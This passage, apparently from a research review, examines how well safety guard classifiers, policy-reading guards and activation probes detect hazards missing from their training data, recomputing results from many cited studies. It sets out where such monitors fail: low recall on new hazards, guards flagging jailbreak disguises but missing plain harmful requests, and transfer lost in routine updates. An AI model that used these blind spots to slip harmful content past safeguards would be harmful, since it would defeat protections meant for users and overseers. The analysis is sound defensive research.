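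The corrected rate of 3.1% is also lower than the published review figures suggest. In the second of two rounds, reviewers checked 74% of the misses. If 77% of those had wrong labels, the false-negative rate would fall to about 4.3%. The difference could come from averaging across benchmarks or from a higher share of wrong labels in that round. Many of the misses are probably labelling errors, but 3.1% is too favourable to rely on.

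The true rate, whatever it is, applies to hazards that HaloGuard's developers anticipated. The constitution covers everything from nuclear weapons to animal cruelty, with a catch-all policy for general harm, and the benchmarks test mostly the same subjects. The one large area left out is abusive speech that doesn't ask for anything, which the model scores near zero, as intended. To cover it, the developers plan to write new categories and generate new data, which would transfer the method to a new hazard. Testing whether the classifier itself transfers would require removing a policy such as fraud, along with every example generated from it, and retraining the model.

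## Experiments that leave a hazard out of training

Very few researchers have removed a hazard from a guard model's training data, retrained the model and measured how much of that hazard it still catches. Some tests that sound similar, such as the one in *ProGuard*, removed categories only at test time. The most direct public test is in an appendix to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. Its guard model, LEG, labels a prompt safe or unsafe and picks out the words that make it unsafe.

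### Four topics removed from WildGuardMix

The researchers chose four risk topics at random from WildGuardMix, deleted all the unsafe training prompts on those topics, and trained a second copy of LEG on the rest. They compared it with a copy trained on all the data. Both copies have 86 million parameters, which is small for a guard model.

| Removed topic | Test prompts | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it | Prompts caught with it | Prompts caught without it |
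|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 31 | 87.3 | 62.2 | 24 | 14 |
| False or misleading information | 44 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 43 | 43 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 60 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 49 | 48 |
| Violence and physical harm | 40 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 39 | 40 |

The test prompt counts come from *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the dataset. The last two columns are calculated from the F1 scores, assuming that each topic's test set contains only harmful prompts. This makes precision always 100%, so F1 equals 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. All eight scores then match a whole number of prompts, so the assumption is very likely correct.

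On three of the four topics, removing the topic from training changed the number of prompts caught by at most one, which is a good result for transfer. On the fourth, copyright, recall fell from 77% to 45%. The samples are small, though. Catching 48 of 60 fraud prompts is compatible with a true recall of about 68% to 88%.

Test sets with only harmful prompts also can't be used to measure false positives. The researchers don't report how often the second copy flagged harmless prompts, and a model that flagged more prompts of every kind would do just as well in this table. The second copy probably didn't do that, because it trained on fewer harmful prompts and the same harmless ones, which should make a model flag less.

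### How new the removed topics were

The researchers conclude that LEG learns "higher-level semantic signals associated with unsafe behavior" and doesn't depend on topic words. Their results fit this explanation, but the removed topics were less new to the model than their removal from training suggests.

The misinformation result is the weakest evidence about generalization, because WildGuardMix has a second category for misinformation that causes material harm, and it stayed in the training data. The second copy of LEG was therefore trained on many requests to write false claims.

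Fraud and violence also resembled topics that stayed in training. The dataset contains about 1,600 training prompts on cyberattacks, 2,400 that encourage unethical or unsafe actions and 7,650 labelled "other harms". A request to trick a pensioner out of her savings, for example, is much like a request to trick her out of her password. Between ten and twelve topics remained in training, since the researchers count 14 topics in one appendix and 16 in another.

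The dataset's topics also share a method of generating prompts. GPT-4 wrote many of the harmful prompts from the same instruction, with only the topic's name and description changed, and wrote harmless lookalikes from a different instruction. A classifier could partly learn to detect which instruction produced a prompt, which would help it on any topic in the dataset but not on prompts from real users.

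Copyright is the most informative of the four because it is the least like the others. Someone who asks for the full text of a novel doesn't threaten anybody or ask how to avoid getting caught. Even with copyright in its training data, LEG scored only 47.7 at picking out the unsafe words in copyright prompts. Its next-lowest score on any topic was 67.6. If the wording of a request gives little sign of harm, a model has to learn the specific rule the request breaks, and the second copy had no copyright examples to learn it from.

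The harmless training prompts may have made this worse. WildGuardMix includes harmless questions about copyright, such as whether a student may write a sequel to a favourite book. Only unsafe prompts have a risk topic, so these questions presumably stayed in the training data after the researchers removed the copyright violations. If so, the second copy would have learned that copyright questions are safe, much as the chemical-weapons classifier learned to treat ransomware as harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because the dataset also contains harmless prompts with violent words, and LEG still caught every violent request.

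*WAtcher* (2026) left each hazard out of training in turn, which gives a fuller picture than leaving out four chosen at random. Its model predicts accidents by robot arms. Recall on the held-out kinds of accident averaged 61.3% and ranged from 44% to 78%. Robot accidents are only distantly similar to dangerous requests, but in both experiments results varied widely around the average, and a developer can't know in advance how well a model will detect a new hazard.

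### Changing the dataset instead of the hazard

LEG lost more when the researchers changed the dataset. They trained a larger version, with 304 million parameters, on each of three datasets and tested it on all three. The scores are F1 for unsafe prompts, averaged over three training runs:

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
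| WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |

The model trained on WildGuardMix has an F1 of 87.7 on the WildGuardMix test prompts and 61.7 on ToxicChat. This drop is not by itself evidence of poor transfer, because F1 falls when harm is rarer, and fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, compared with 46% of the WildGuardMix test prompts. For example, a model with a precision and recall of 87.7% on WildGuardMix would have a false-positive rate of about 10.5%. With the same recall and false-positive rate on a dataset that is 7% unsafe, its F1 would be only 54.

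Comparing scores within each column avoids this problem. On ToxicChat, the model trained on WildGuardMix scored 17 points lower than the model trained on ToxicChat. Across all three test sets, training on a different dataset lowered scores by an average of 12 points. The real drop may be larger, since about 10% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts are nearly identical in wording to a WildGuardMix training prompt. WildGuardMix includes 3,099 prompts from the first version of Aegis, which probably explains the overlap.

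The hazards in these datasets overlap heavily. The datasets differ more in who wrote the prompts, how they wrote them and which rules the annotators followed. Leaving fraud out of a guard model's training data apparently harms its performance less than testing it on prompts about familiar hazards from a new source. The hate speech studies showed the same pattern.

Classifiers do worse on new datasets partly because they learn to recognise the datasets they were trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text. With ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When he left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. A classifier given the same activations identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. Many of the datasets are entirely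 malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset is often enough to get the label right.

The losses were also hard to predict. The probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when it hadn't trained on them, though both are collections of harmful requests. Fomin tried seven remedies, including domain-adversarial training, and none improved the results by more than 0.7 points.

LEG's held-out topics came from the same dataset as its training data, so the test did not measure errors caused by new users and new phrasing. A new hazard in real use would bring both, and recall would probably be lower than in the experiment.

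### Hazards that take expertise to recognise

LEG's four topics don't require specialist knowledge, but the harmful requests in *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) often do. The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia, then had GPT-4o write harmful requests around them. One request asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so this is a request for help misleading investors. A guard model that hadn't learned the financial meaning would probably let it through.

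The researchers trained a guard model on 19,907 specialist examples and 36,746 general ones, then retrained it without the specialist examples. Its F1 score on specialist prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3. The model evidently got most of its ability to recognise these prompts from the general examples and pretraining. WildGuard, a general guard model trained by another team, had a similar score of 84.4.

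When the guard model judged answers instead of prompts, removing the specialist data lowered F1 only slightly, from 92.7 to 92.0. This is probably because answers state explicitly what the jargon in a question only implies. Output classifiers may therefore transfer to a new technical hazard more easily than input classifiers.

Part of the 8-point loss on prompts may reflect writing style rather than expertise. GPT-4o wrote the harmful prompts around a term, while the harmless ones were Wikipedia articles turned into questions. A model trained on the specialist examples learns this difference in style along with the subject, and the test prompts have the same difference. On the other hand, the removed hazards weren't entirely new to the model, because the general data fell under the same 13 harm categories, which include fraud and unqualified professional advice.

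Some labels are also debatable. The dataset counts a request for help with risk-free arbitrage betting as harmful, although according to the attached explanation the practice isn't always illegal. People with banking experience checked the financial test examples, but nobody with equivalent expertise checked the medical and legal ones.

In a further experiment, Choi and colleagues used jailbreak techniques to disguise harmful specialist requests. Several general guard models caught more of the disguised requests than the plain ones. The researchers suspect that these models detect the disguise rather than the harmful content. A guard model could therefore have a high detection rate on jailbreaks in a new domain but still miss many plain requests.

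Finance, medicine and law are also easier tests than weapons, because Wikipedia explains all the technical terms in the dataset and a model's pretraining data probably contains many passages about them.

### Nineteen guard models in eight domains

Researchers can cover many more hazards by testing guard models that are already trained, but then they cannot control the training data. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation.

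The benchmark is based on more than 150 policy documents, including company codes of conduct, platform rules and guidance from bar associations. GPT-4o helped extract over 1,000 rules from them. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with safe versions that kept the subject but reversed the intent. The benchmark has about as many safe examples as unsafe ones.

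These are the F1 scores of some of the guard models:

| Guard model | Social media (messaging) | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 33.1 | 23.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 28.3 | 61.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
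| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Middling F1 scores in this table are weaker results than they seem, because a model that flags everything scores 66.7 on a test set that is half unsafe. Llama Guard 2 scored 62.2 on law with a recall of 86.6%. If half of the legal examples are unsafe, it must have flagged about 92% of the safe ones too, so it couldn't tell safe examples from unsafe ones.

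The same problem undermines Kang and colleagues' finding that larger guard models aren't always better. Their evidence is that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 has a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version, 0.485 against 0.423. But the smaller model's F1 and recall are both close to 50% in every domain, which is what random guessing would produce.

WildGuard's results are more encouraging. Its training data covered general harms, including fraud, but not financial regulations. It still caught 77% of the unsafe finance examples and, judging by its F1 score, flagged only about 1% of the safe ones. It caught only half of the unsafe code examples.

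Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models specialise by domain but perform consistently within one. The table only partly supports the claim about specialisation, because general differences between the models seem to matter more. Granite Guardian is particularly strong in finance and education, and a guard based on GPT-4o has the best scores on social media. But five of the 19 models score above 50 on all twelve of the benchmark's test sets, and four score below 27 on every one.

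The evidence that classifiers score consistently within a domain is also mixed. Granite Guardian scored 80.1 and 78.7 on two sets of human resources examples, but both sets come from the conduct rules of large technology companies, so the hazards are nearly the same. In the general regulation domain, the GPT-4o guard scored 74.5 on examples based on the EU's data protection law and 50.8 on those based on its AI Act.

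### What changed between Llama Guard versions

As Meta widened the training data for Llama Guard over four generations, the classifier's average F1 over 23 risk categories rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, measured on examples based on Instagram's rules. F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 for hate speech, which earlier versions already handled well, fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

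Instagram belongs to Meta, so its rules probably resemble the ones Llama Guard learned. Outside social media, Llama Guard 4 scored lower than Llama Guard 2 in every domain. Some of that difference is misleading, because Llama Guard 2 flagged so many safe legal texts. But on the examples based on data protection law, recall was 60% for Llama Guard 2, 25% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 3% for Llama Guard 4. Better coverage of the hazards in one company's rules didn't carry over to these examples.

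Meta may have given Llama Guard 4 a narrower definition of a privacy violation, so the result does not show that the model lost the ability to recognize one. An employer that keeps job applications for too long can break data protection law, but a company that wants its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests has little reason to block a question about storing applications.

Any low score on this benchmark therefore has at least two possible causes. The guard model may never have seen the hazard in training, or its developers' policy may allow content that the benchmark's rules forbid. Only the first is a failure to transfer. OpenAI's text moderation tool, which was not designed to detect insider trading, scored 0.0 on finance and law.

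The threshold is a third possible cause. Across the guard models, average precision on social media was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479, so a lower threshold might have caught many more of the unsafe examples. Kang and colleagues couldn't check this for every model because several commercial tools don't provide their scores. Guard models that take a written policy as input partly avoid the problem, since a tester can give them the benchmark's rules.

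### Chemistry, biology and cybersecurity

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a classifier on one of these three hazards and reports its recall on another. The closest is in Martin and Roger's *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026). They fine-tuned open Qwen3 models on about 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help causing cyber harm. After training, the models also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation, even though the prompt asked only about cyberattacks.

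Martin and Roger call this "overflowing" and consider it a failure, because the model answers a broader question than the one in its prompt. But for a developer who hopes to catch hazards missing from the training data, it is a sign that the classifier transfers.

This seems to conflict with the expectation that Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifier would ignore ransomware, but the difference probably lies in the harmless examples. In the cyber dataset, these are about legitimate security work, such as learning how phishing works or testing a client's network with permission. None of the rules for generating them call for requests about chemical weapons or other hazards, so training did not teach the model to let those through.

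The rules for the cyber data also list clear criminal intent and attempts to avoid detection as reasons to block a request, and the generator's prompt included an instruction to avoid grey areas. Intent alone would therefore separate most of the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and harmful chemical requests share that feature. This supports the earlier suggestion that some transfer happens by default and that labelling other hazards as harmless removes it.

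The experiment can't show how much protection this transfer would give. Martin and Roger report the model's confidence that each kind of text meets the definition, but not the share of chemical requests it would catch at a fixed false-positive rate. They don't report whether training on chemical harm overflows into cyber, and they have no biology data. The same pipeline generated both their cyber and chemical datasets. If the test used those chemical conversations, some of the overflow could come from a shared writing style.

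Further training on general instructions also largely stopped the model from flagging the other hazards, while its performance on cyber harm, the original hazard, fell only slightly. A developer who relied on this kind of transfer could lose it in a routine update, and tests on the original hazard would show almost no change.

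## Classifiers that are given a written policy at run time

Some guard models take a written policy as input along with the text they classify. A developer who learns of a new hazard can write a rule for it and use it the same day, without retraining the model or relying on an older classifier to catch the hazard. Coverage then depends on whether the model can apply a rule it wasn't trained on.

### One request under two policies

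Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Which woods in Yorkshire still have lady's slipper orchids?" A garden centre and a nature reserve use the same guard model with different policies:

| Policy | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Flag requests for help with digging up wild plants | Harmless |
| Flag requests for the location of protected plants | Harmful |

An ordinary classifier gives the request a single score, so any one threshold gives the wrong result for either the garden centre or the reserve. A guard that also takes the policy as input can be right for both, because their policies differ.

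Adding the policy to the input turns concept shift into covariate shift. In the earlier example, half of all items were cyber requests labelled harmless in training but harmful in use, so λ in the Ben-David bound was 0.5. Once the input includes the rule, a ransomware request under a chemistry rule is a different input from the same request under a cyber rule, so one classifier can label both correctly and λ falls to 0. But half the divergence can rise from 0 to 1, because no input with the new rule occurred in training. The error on the new rule could then be anything from 0 to 1. Developers train these guards on thousands of rules in the hope that a new one will resemble some of the old ones.

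### From lists of harms to written policies

Meta trained its first Llama Guard, released in 2023, on a fixed list of harms, but users could give it a different list at run time, either alone ("zero-shot") or with a few labelled examples ("few-shot"). *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama Guard's zero-shot performance was limited outside subjects related to toxicity.

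In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify text according to any policy the developer writes. Each model reasons in writing about how the policy applies to a text and then gives its verdict. A traditional classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI recommends the new approach when a harm is emerging or changing, or when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier.

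OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 46.3% accuracy for the larger model, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Accuracy on individual policies would be higher. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each.

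### Learning safety from business rules

Hoover and colleagues built their guard, DynaGuard, to enforce whatever rules a company might have. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with help from language models, and combined them into 40,000 policies. Typical rules are "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion". Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data.

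DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 73.1 on DynaBench, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's 70.1. WildGuard scored 20.9 and Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1. Their low scores are unsurprising because both were trained to detect harms such as violence and hate, while DynaBench tests for violations such as unauthorised discounts.

A smaller experiment says more about transfer. Hoover and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different data and tested each version on both safety and business rules:

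| Training data | F1 on WildGuard's safety test | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Business rules | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Learning to apply rules evidently helps with safety much more than the reverse. Training on business rules alone raised the safety score by 27 points, or 70% of the gain from training on safety data. Training on safety data raised the score on business rules by less than 7 points.

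This is one of the better results for transfer in the literature on guard models, with two reservations. The untrained model may have flagged too few violations, in which case any practice at finding them would have helped. And WildGuard's harms probably appeared often in the model's pretraining data, so the model had little to learn from a rule against them.

### Four websites and a fifth

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar guard by leaving out one domain at a time. The model, PolicyGuard-4B, takes a rule and a record of what an AI agent did on a website, and classifies whether the agent broke the rule. One rule is "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". The records come from five domains: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a map and the software site GitLab. GPT-4o drafted two or three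 rules for each of 733 records, and the researchers paired records with rules to make about 60,000 examples.

They tested the model on each of the five domains in turn after training it on the other four. Accuracy averaged 93.3% on the domains it was trained on and 90.8% on the domain left out. Scores on the left-out domain ranged from 90.2% for the map to 91.7% for the shop.

Even this small drop may overstate how much accuracy falls on a new domain. The main test used all five domains but kept each record entirely in training or entirely in testing, and accuracy was 90.1%. The 93.3% may be higher because some records appeared in both training and testing. If so, changing the website barely reduced accuracy.

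But the domains are websites, and a new website is a much smaller change than a new hazard. A rule about asking before deleting something works the same way on GitLab as on a shopping site. The same models also wrote the rules and most of the labels for all five domains. When people relabelled 287 examples, they agreed with the existing labels 89.8% of the time. A guard that scores above 90% has therefore probably learned some of the labelling model's biases as well as the task.

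Larger general-purpose models did nearly as well without this training. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, was 89.6% accurate when prompted with the rule, compared with 69.0% for the Qwen model that PolicyGuard started from. Much of the training's benefit may therefore come from giving a small, fast model an ability that larger ones already have.

### Eight image categories that were partly familiar

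In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the image guard SafeVision on eight categories outside its ten training categories: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. They gave each model a policy for the new categories and four examples described in words, since harmful images are hard to obtain. The 8-billion-parameter SafeVision did about as well as two general models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-26B, and much better than two specialised guards, LLaVAGuard and Llama Guard 3.

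SafeVision's training categories already covered most of these categories. Its category for weapons and substance abuse includes alcohol, drugs and guns, and had more than 28,000 training images. Its definition of hate covers bullying, and its definition of disasters covers fires. Only gambling and cults look clearly new, so the experiment mostly shows that the guard can apply a narrower label to content covered in its training. The comparison with Llama Guard 3 was also uneven, because that model can't use the examples.

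SafeVision's 2-billion-parameter version kept using its old categories even when the prompt defined new ones. The larger version improved as the number of examples rose to four, then got worse with more. Training on fixed categories can evidently make a model less able to follow a new policy.

Xu and colleagues trained SafeVision so that it couldn't succeed by memorising which images were bad. For each image, they included a question in which the policy lacked the correct category, and the right response was to decline to answer. In one demonstration, they asked SafeVision to treat a nude artwork first as adult content and then as normal content, and it followed both instructions. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-26B didn't, though a single image is weak evidence for a general difference.

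### Unseen policies and unseen formats

The guard in *UniGuard* has only 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, and included no custom policies. They then tested it on DynaBench, on Wen and colleagues' benchmark of website rules, and on ATBench, a set of agent records in an unfamiliar format. These are the F1 scores:

| Guard | ATBench | Website rules | DynaBench |
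|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, UniGuard's starting point | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 | 87.6 (trained on similar data) | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 (trained on similar data) |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

UniGuard's 60-point gain on website rules is misleadingly large because the starting model flagged almost nothing. About 42% of the examples in that benchmark are violations, so a guard that flagged everything would score 59.5. UniGuard scores only about 5 points higher than that, and DynaGuard scores no higher.

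The test setup can also change a score a lot. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports an F1 of 77.0 for DynaGuard-4B on the same website benchmark, 18 points higher than the score in *UniGuard*. Different prompts or a different selection of examples could explain the gap, but either way, a difference of a few points between two of these guards is weak evidence that one is better.

Adding policies to UniGuard's training had a narrow effect. Including website rules raised its score on the benchmark for those rules from 64.8 to 70.3, but raised its DynaBench score by only 0.4. UniGuard's training also penalized misplaced confidence, which helped its confidence thresholds work on new benchmarks. The researchers chose a threshold meant to let the guard decide at least 80% of cases itself and pass the rest to a reviewer. On the three new benchmarks, it decided 73% to 78% of cases, while a version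 trained without the penalty decided only 34% to 42%.

*UniGuard* distinguishes unseen policies from unseen content, such as a new safety domain, and tests only new policies and formats. The researchers write that they "do not claim robustness to entirely new safety domains". The same caution applies to PolicyGuard, and to SafeVision except perhaps on gambling and cults.

### Whether the guard uses the rule

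A guard can get good results while making little use of its policy, because text that breaks a rule often looks bad even without the policy. Li and colleagues tested for this by taking DynaBench conversations that broke a rule and deleting only the broken rules from the policy, which changed the correct label to safe.

DynaGuard-8B's verdict changed to safe in only 36% of cases, compared with 64% for an ordinary Qwen3-4B and 82% for the same model when it reasoned in writing first. The ordinary Qwen model's figure is misleadingly high because it missed most violations even with the full policy and so tended to answer "safe" regardless. But DynaGuard's result is still poor, and suggests that it often flags a conversation for reasons unrelated to the rules it was given. When Li and colleagues reordered the rules on another benchmark, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy also fell, from 81.7% to an average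 of 74.2%.

Martin and Roger saw something similar when their monitor for cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms. This kind of error makes a new rule hard to test, since a guard might flag every request about orchid theft even without a rule against it. The developer would have to run the same requests with and without the rule to see whether it has any effect.

Li and colleagues built their guard, LPG, to depend more on the policy. They varied the list of rules across training examples and made the guard name the rule that a text broke. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG's accuracy was 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. Getting a small guard to follow the exact policy it is given remains difficult.

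### Time, computing power and wording

Written reasoning makes these guards slow. On the altered DynaBench, Qwen3-4B took 0.23 seconds per example without it and 7.0 seconds with it. LPG replaces the written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no words, which takes 0.87 seconds and lowers accuracy by about one point. PolicyGuard gives only a label and takes 0.02 seconds, though this was measured on faster hardware and a different task. Giving SafeVision four examples along with the policy raised its time per image from 0.31 to 0.77 seconds. A delay of several seconds per check would be too slow for an output classifier that rescores an answer after every token, as Anthropic's does.

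OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of the total computing power for some launches to safety reasoning. To limit this computing in areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers that pick out relevant content, then sends only that content to its internal policy-reading model. This is sensible for known hazards, but catching new ones again depends on whether the small classifiers generalize to them. If none of them picks out questions about orchids, those questions never reach the model that could apply the orchid rule.

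OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can give reasonable results with about 10,000. The guide also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and warns that each additional policy slightly lowers accuracy. HaloGuard's constitution has 46 policies, which would take up 18,400 to 27,600 tokens at 400 to 600 tokens each. A developer with that many policies would probably have to split them over several calls and pay for each one.

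### What a rule cannot supply

A guard model given a written policy still has to recognise the content that the policy prohibits. A rule against helping people mislead investors is of little use if the model doesn't recognise that a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's valuation. The policy's author could define the term, but would then have to define every other term that a dishonest banker might use. A rule that refers to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention likewise depends on the model recognising those chemicals when a user avoids naming them. OpenAI added no biology or cybersecurity data when it trained gpt-oss-safeguard, so the model's knowledge of those subjects has to come from the underlying gpt-oss model.

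OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than its gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that a fine-tuned classifier beat prompted ones on chemical weapons. However, the larger prompted model that Chen and colleagues used to filter documents scored slightly higher than their fine-tuned one. For a technical hazard, a policy-reading guard is probably best used as a stopgap, since a developer can have a rule working within hours and use it while collecting examples to train a classifier.

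Someone still has to think of a hazard before writing a rule against it. The bank whose guard model let through requests for help with gambling could have written a rule against them at any time, but had no reason to until it noticed the problem. Writing a good rule also requires knowing the hard cases. OpenAI's guide calls for four to six short examples close to the boundary, some harmful and some harmless, and few people could write them for a weapons policy.

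A developer could try to avoid this problem with a catch-all rule, such as "flag anything that would help someone cause serious harm". The developer wouldn't have to foresee each hazard, but the rule would give the guard almost no guidance. The guard would have to rely on what it had already learned about harm to catch orchid theft, or something much worse that nobody has thought of.

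## Reading harmfulness from a model's internal activations

A language model learns a good deal about harm during training, and developers can try to read that knowledge from the model's activations with a probe. If the model represents harmfulness the same way across subjects, a probe trained on requests about chemical weapons should also detect requests for ransomware. There is some evidence that different kinds of harm share features inside a model, but many probes mostly detect wording or subject.

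### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model produces thousands of activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Training fits w and b to labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a text's score depends only on how far its activations lie along that direction.

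Even if a model has a direction for harmfulness in general, a probe may not find it. Suppose a model has just two activations. The first is 1 if the user wants to get away with something, and the second is 1 if the text is about tickets. Three probes learn from the same requests for help forging tickets, but from different harmless examples:

| Request | Activations | Harmless examples: homework | Homework and lost tickets | Homework, lost tickets and orchid theft |
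|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging a ticket | 1, 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Homework | 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Replacing a lost ticket | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stealing an orchid | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

(The weights are 4 and 4, then 8 and 0, then 8 and 8. The constants are −4, −4 and −12.)

If a probe is trained on harmful requests about tickets, and the only harmless examples are homework questions, harmful intent and the subject of tickets predict the label equally well. The probe then gives a request for help stealing orchids the same score as a question about a lost ticket. Adding harmless ticket questions to the training data makes the probe rely on intent, so it detects requests about orchid theft without having been trained on any. Labelling those requests as harmless, as Anthropic did with ransomware for its chemical-weapons classifier, teaches the probe to require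 both harmful intent and the subject of tickets.

The model's activations are the same in all three cases. A probe that fails on a new hazard therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a shared harmfulness feature, and a high score against easy harmless examples doesn't prove that it has one.

### Signs of a shared feature

Some of the best transfer results are for new languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three open models that refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in widely used languages, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages such as Swahili and Khmer. They subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts in ten widely used languages. Scores along the resulting direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in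 most of the 23 languages tested, including some in which the models usually complied with harmful requests.

Scores in the less common languages were lower overall, so a threshold set on the widely used ones could miss harmful prompts. One or two labelled examples of each kind were often enough to set a better threshold. On two outside benchmarks, MultiJail and IndoSafety, the direction from Gemma 2 had balanced accuracies of 0.933 and 0.902, respectively, with a single calibration example. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless prompts that the classifier passes. For Llama 3.1, a classifier that combined ten directions reached 0.765 and 0.713.

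These results support transfer of the representation across languages, but a new hazard is a bigger change than a new language.

In an exploratory report, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace computed and compared directions for seven categories of harm in the open model Olmo 3 7B. The directions for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons were fairly similar, while the one for privacy violations differed most from the rest. They conclude that the model has a shared harm component as well as lasting differences between categories.

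Part of the similarity probably comes from the method. All seven directions use the same set of harmless prompts, and all the harmful prompts come from one other dataset, so any difference in style between the two datasets affects all seven directions. The grouping was already visible before the model had been trained, when it couldn't have reflected an understanding of harm.

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) offers another sign of a shared component. It trained probes for 55 subcategories of harm and found that steering a model along the probes' dominant direction nearly eliminated harmful output, with little loss of usefulness.

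Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked at weights instead of activations. They identified the weights that most helped a model write harmful answers of one kind, such as malware, and set them to zero. This also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, although they removed at most about 0.001% of the model's weights. They excluded prompts that belonged to both the pruning category and the test category.

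This is good evidence that models use some of the same weights to produce different kinds of harmful text. But the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, so recognition must depend at least partly on other weights, which could be specific to each subject.

### What probes learn from easy examples

The case against relying on probes begins with Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on harmless prompts from the dataset Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-back prompts from the same datasets. They then tested the probes on two other harmful datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and on a harmless one, Dolly. These are the shares flagged:

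| Model | Harmful training data | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

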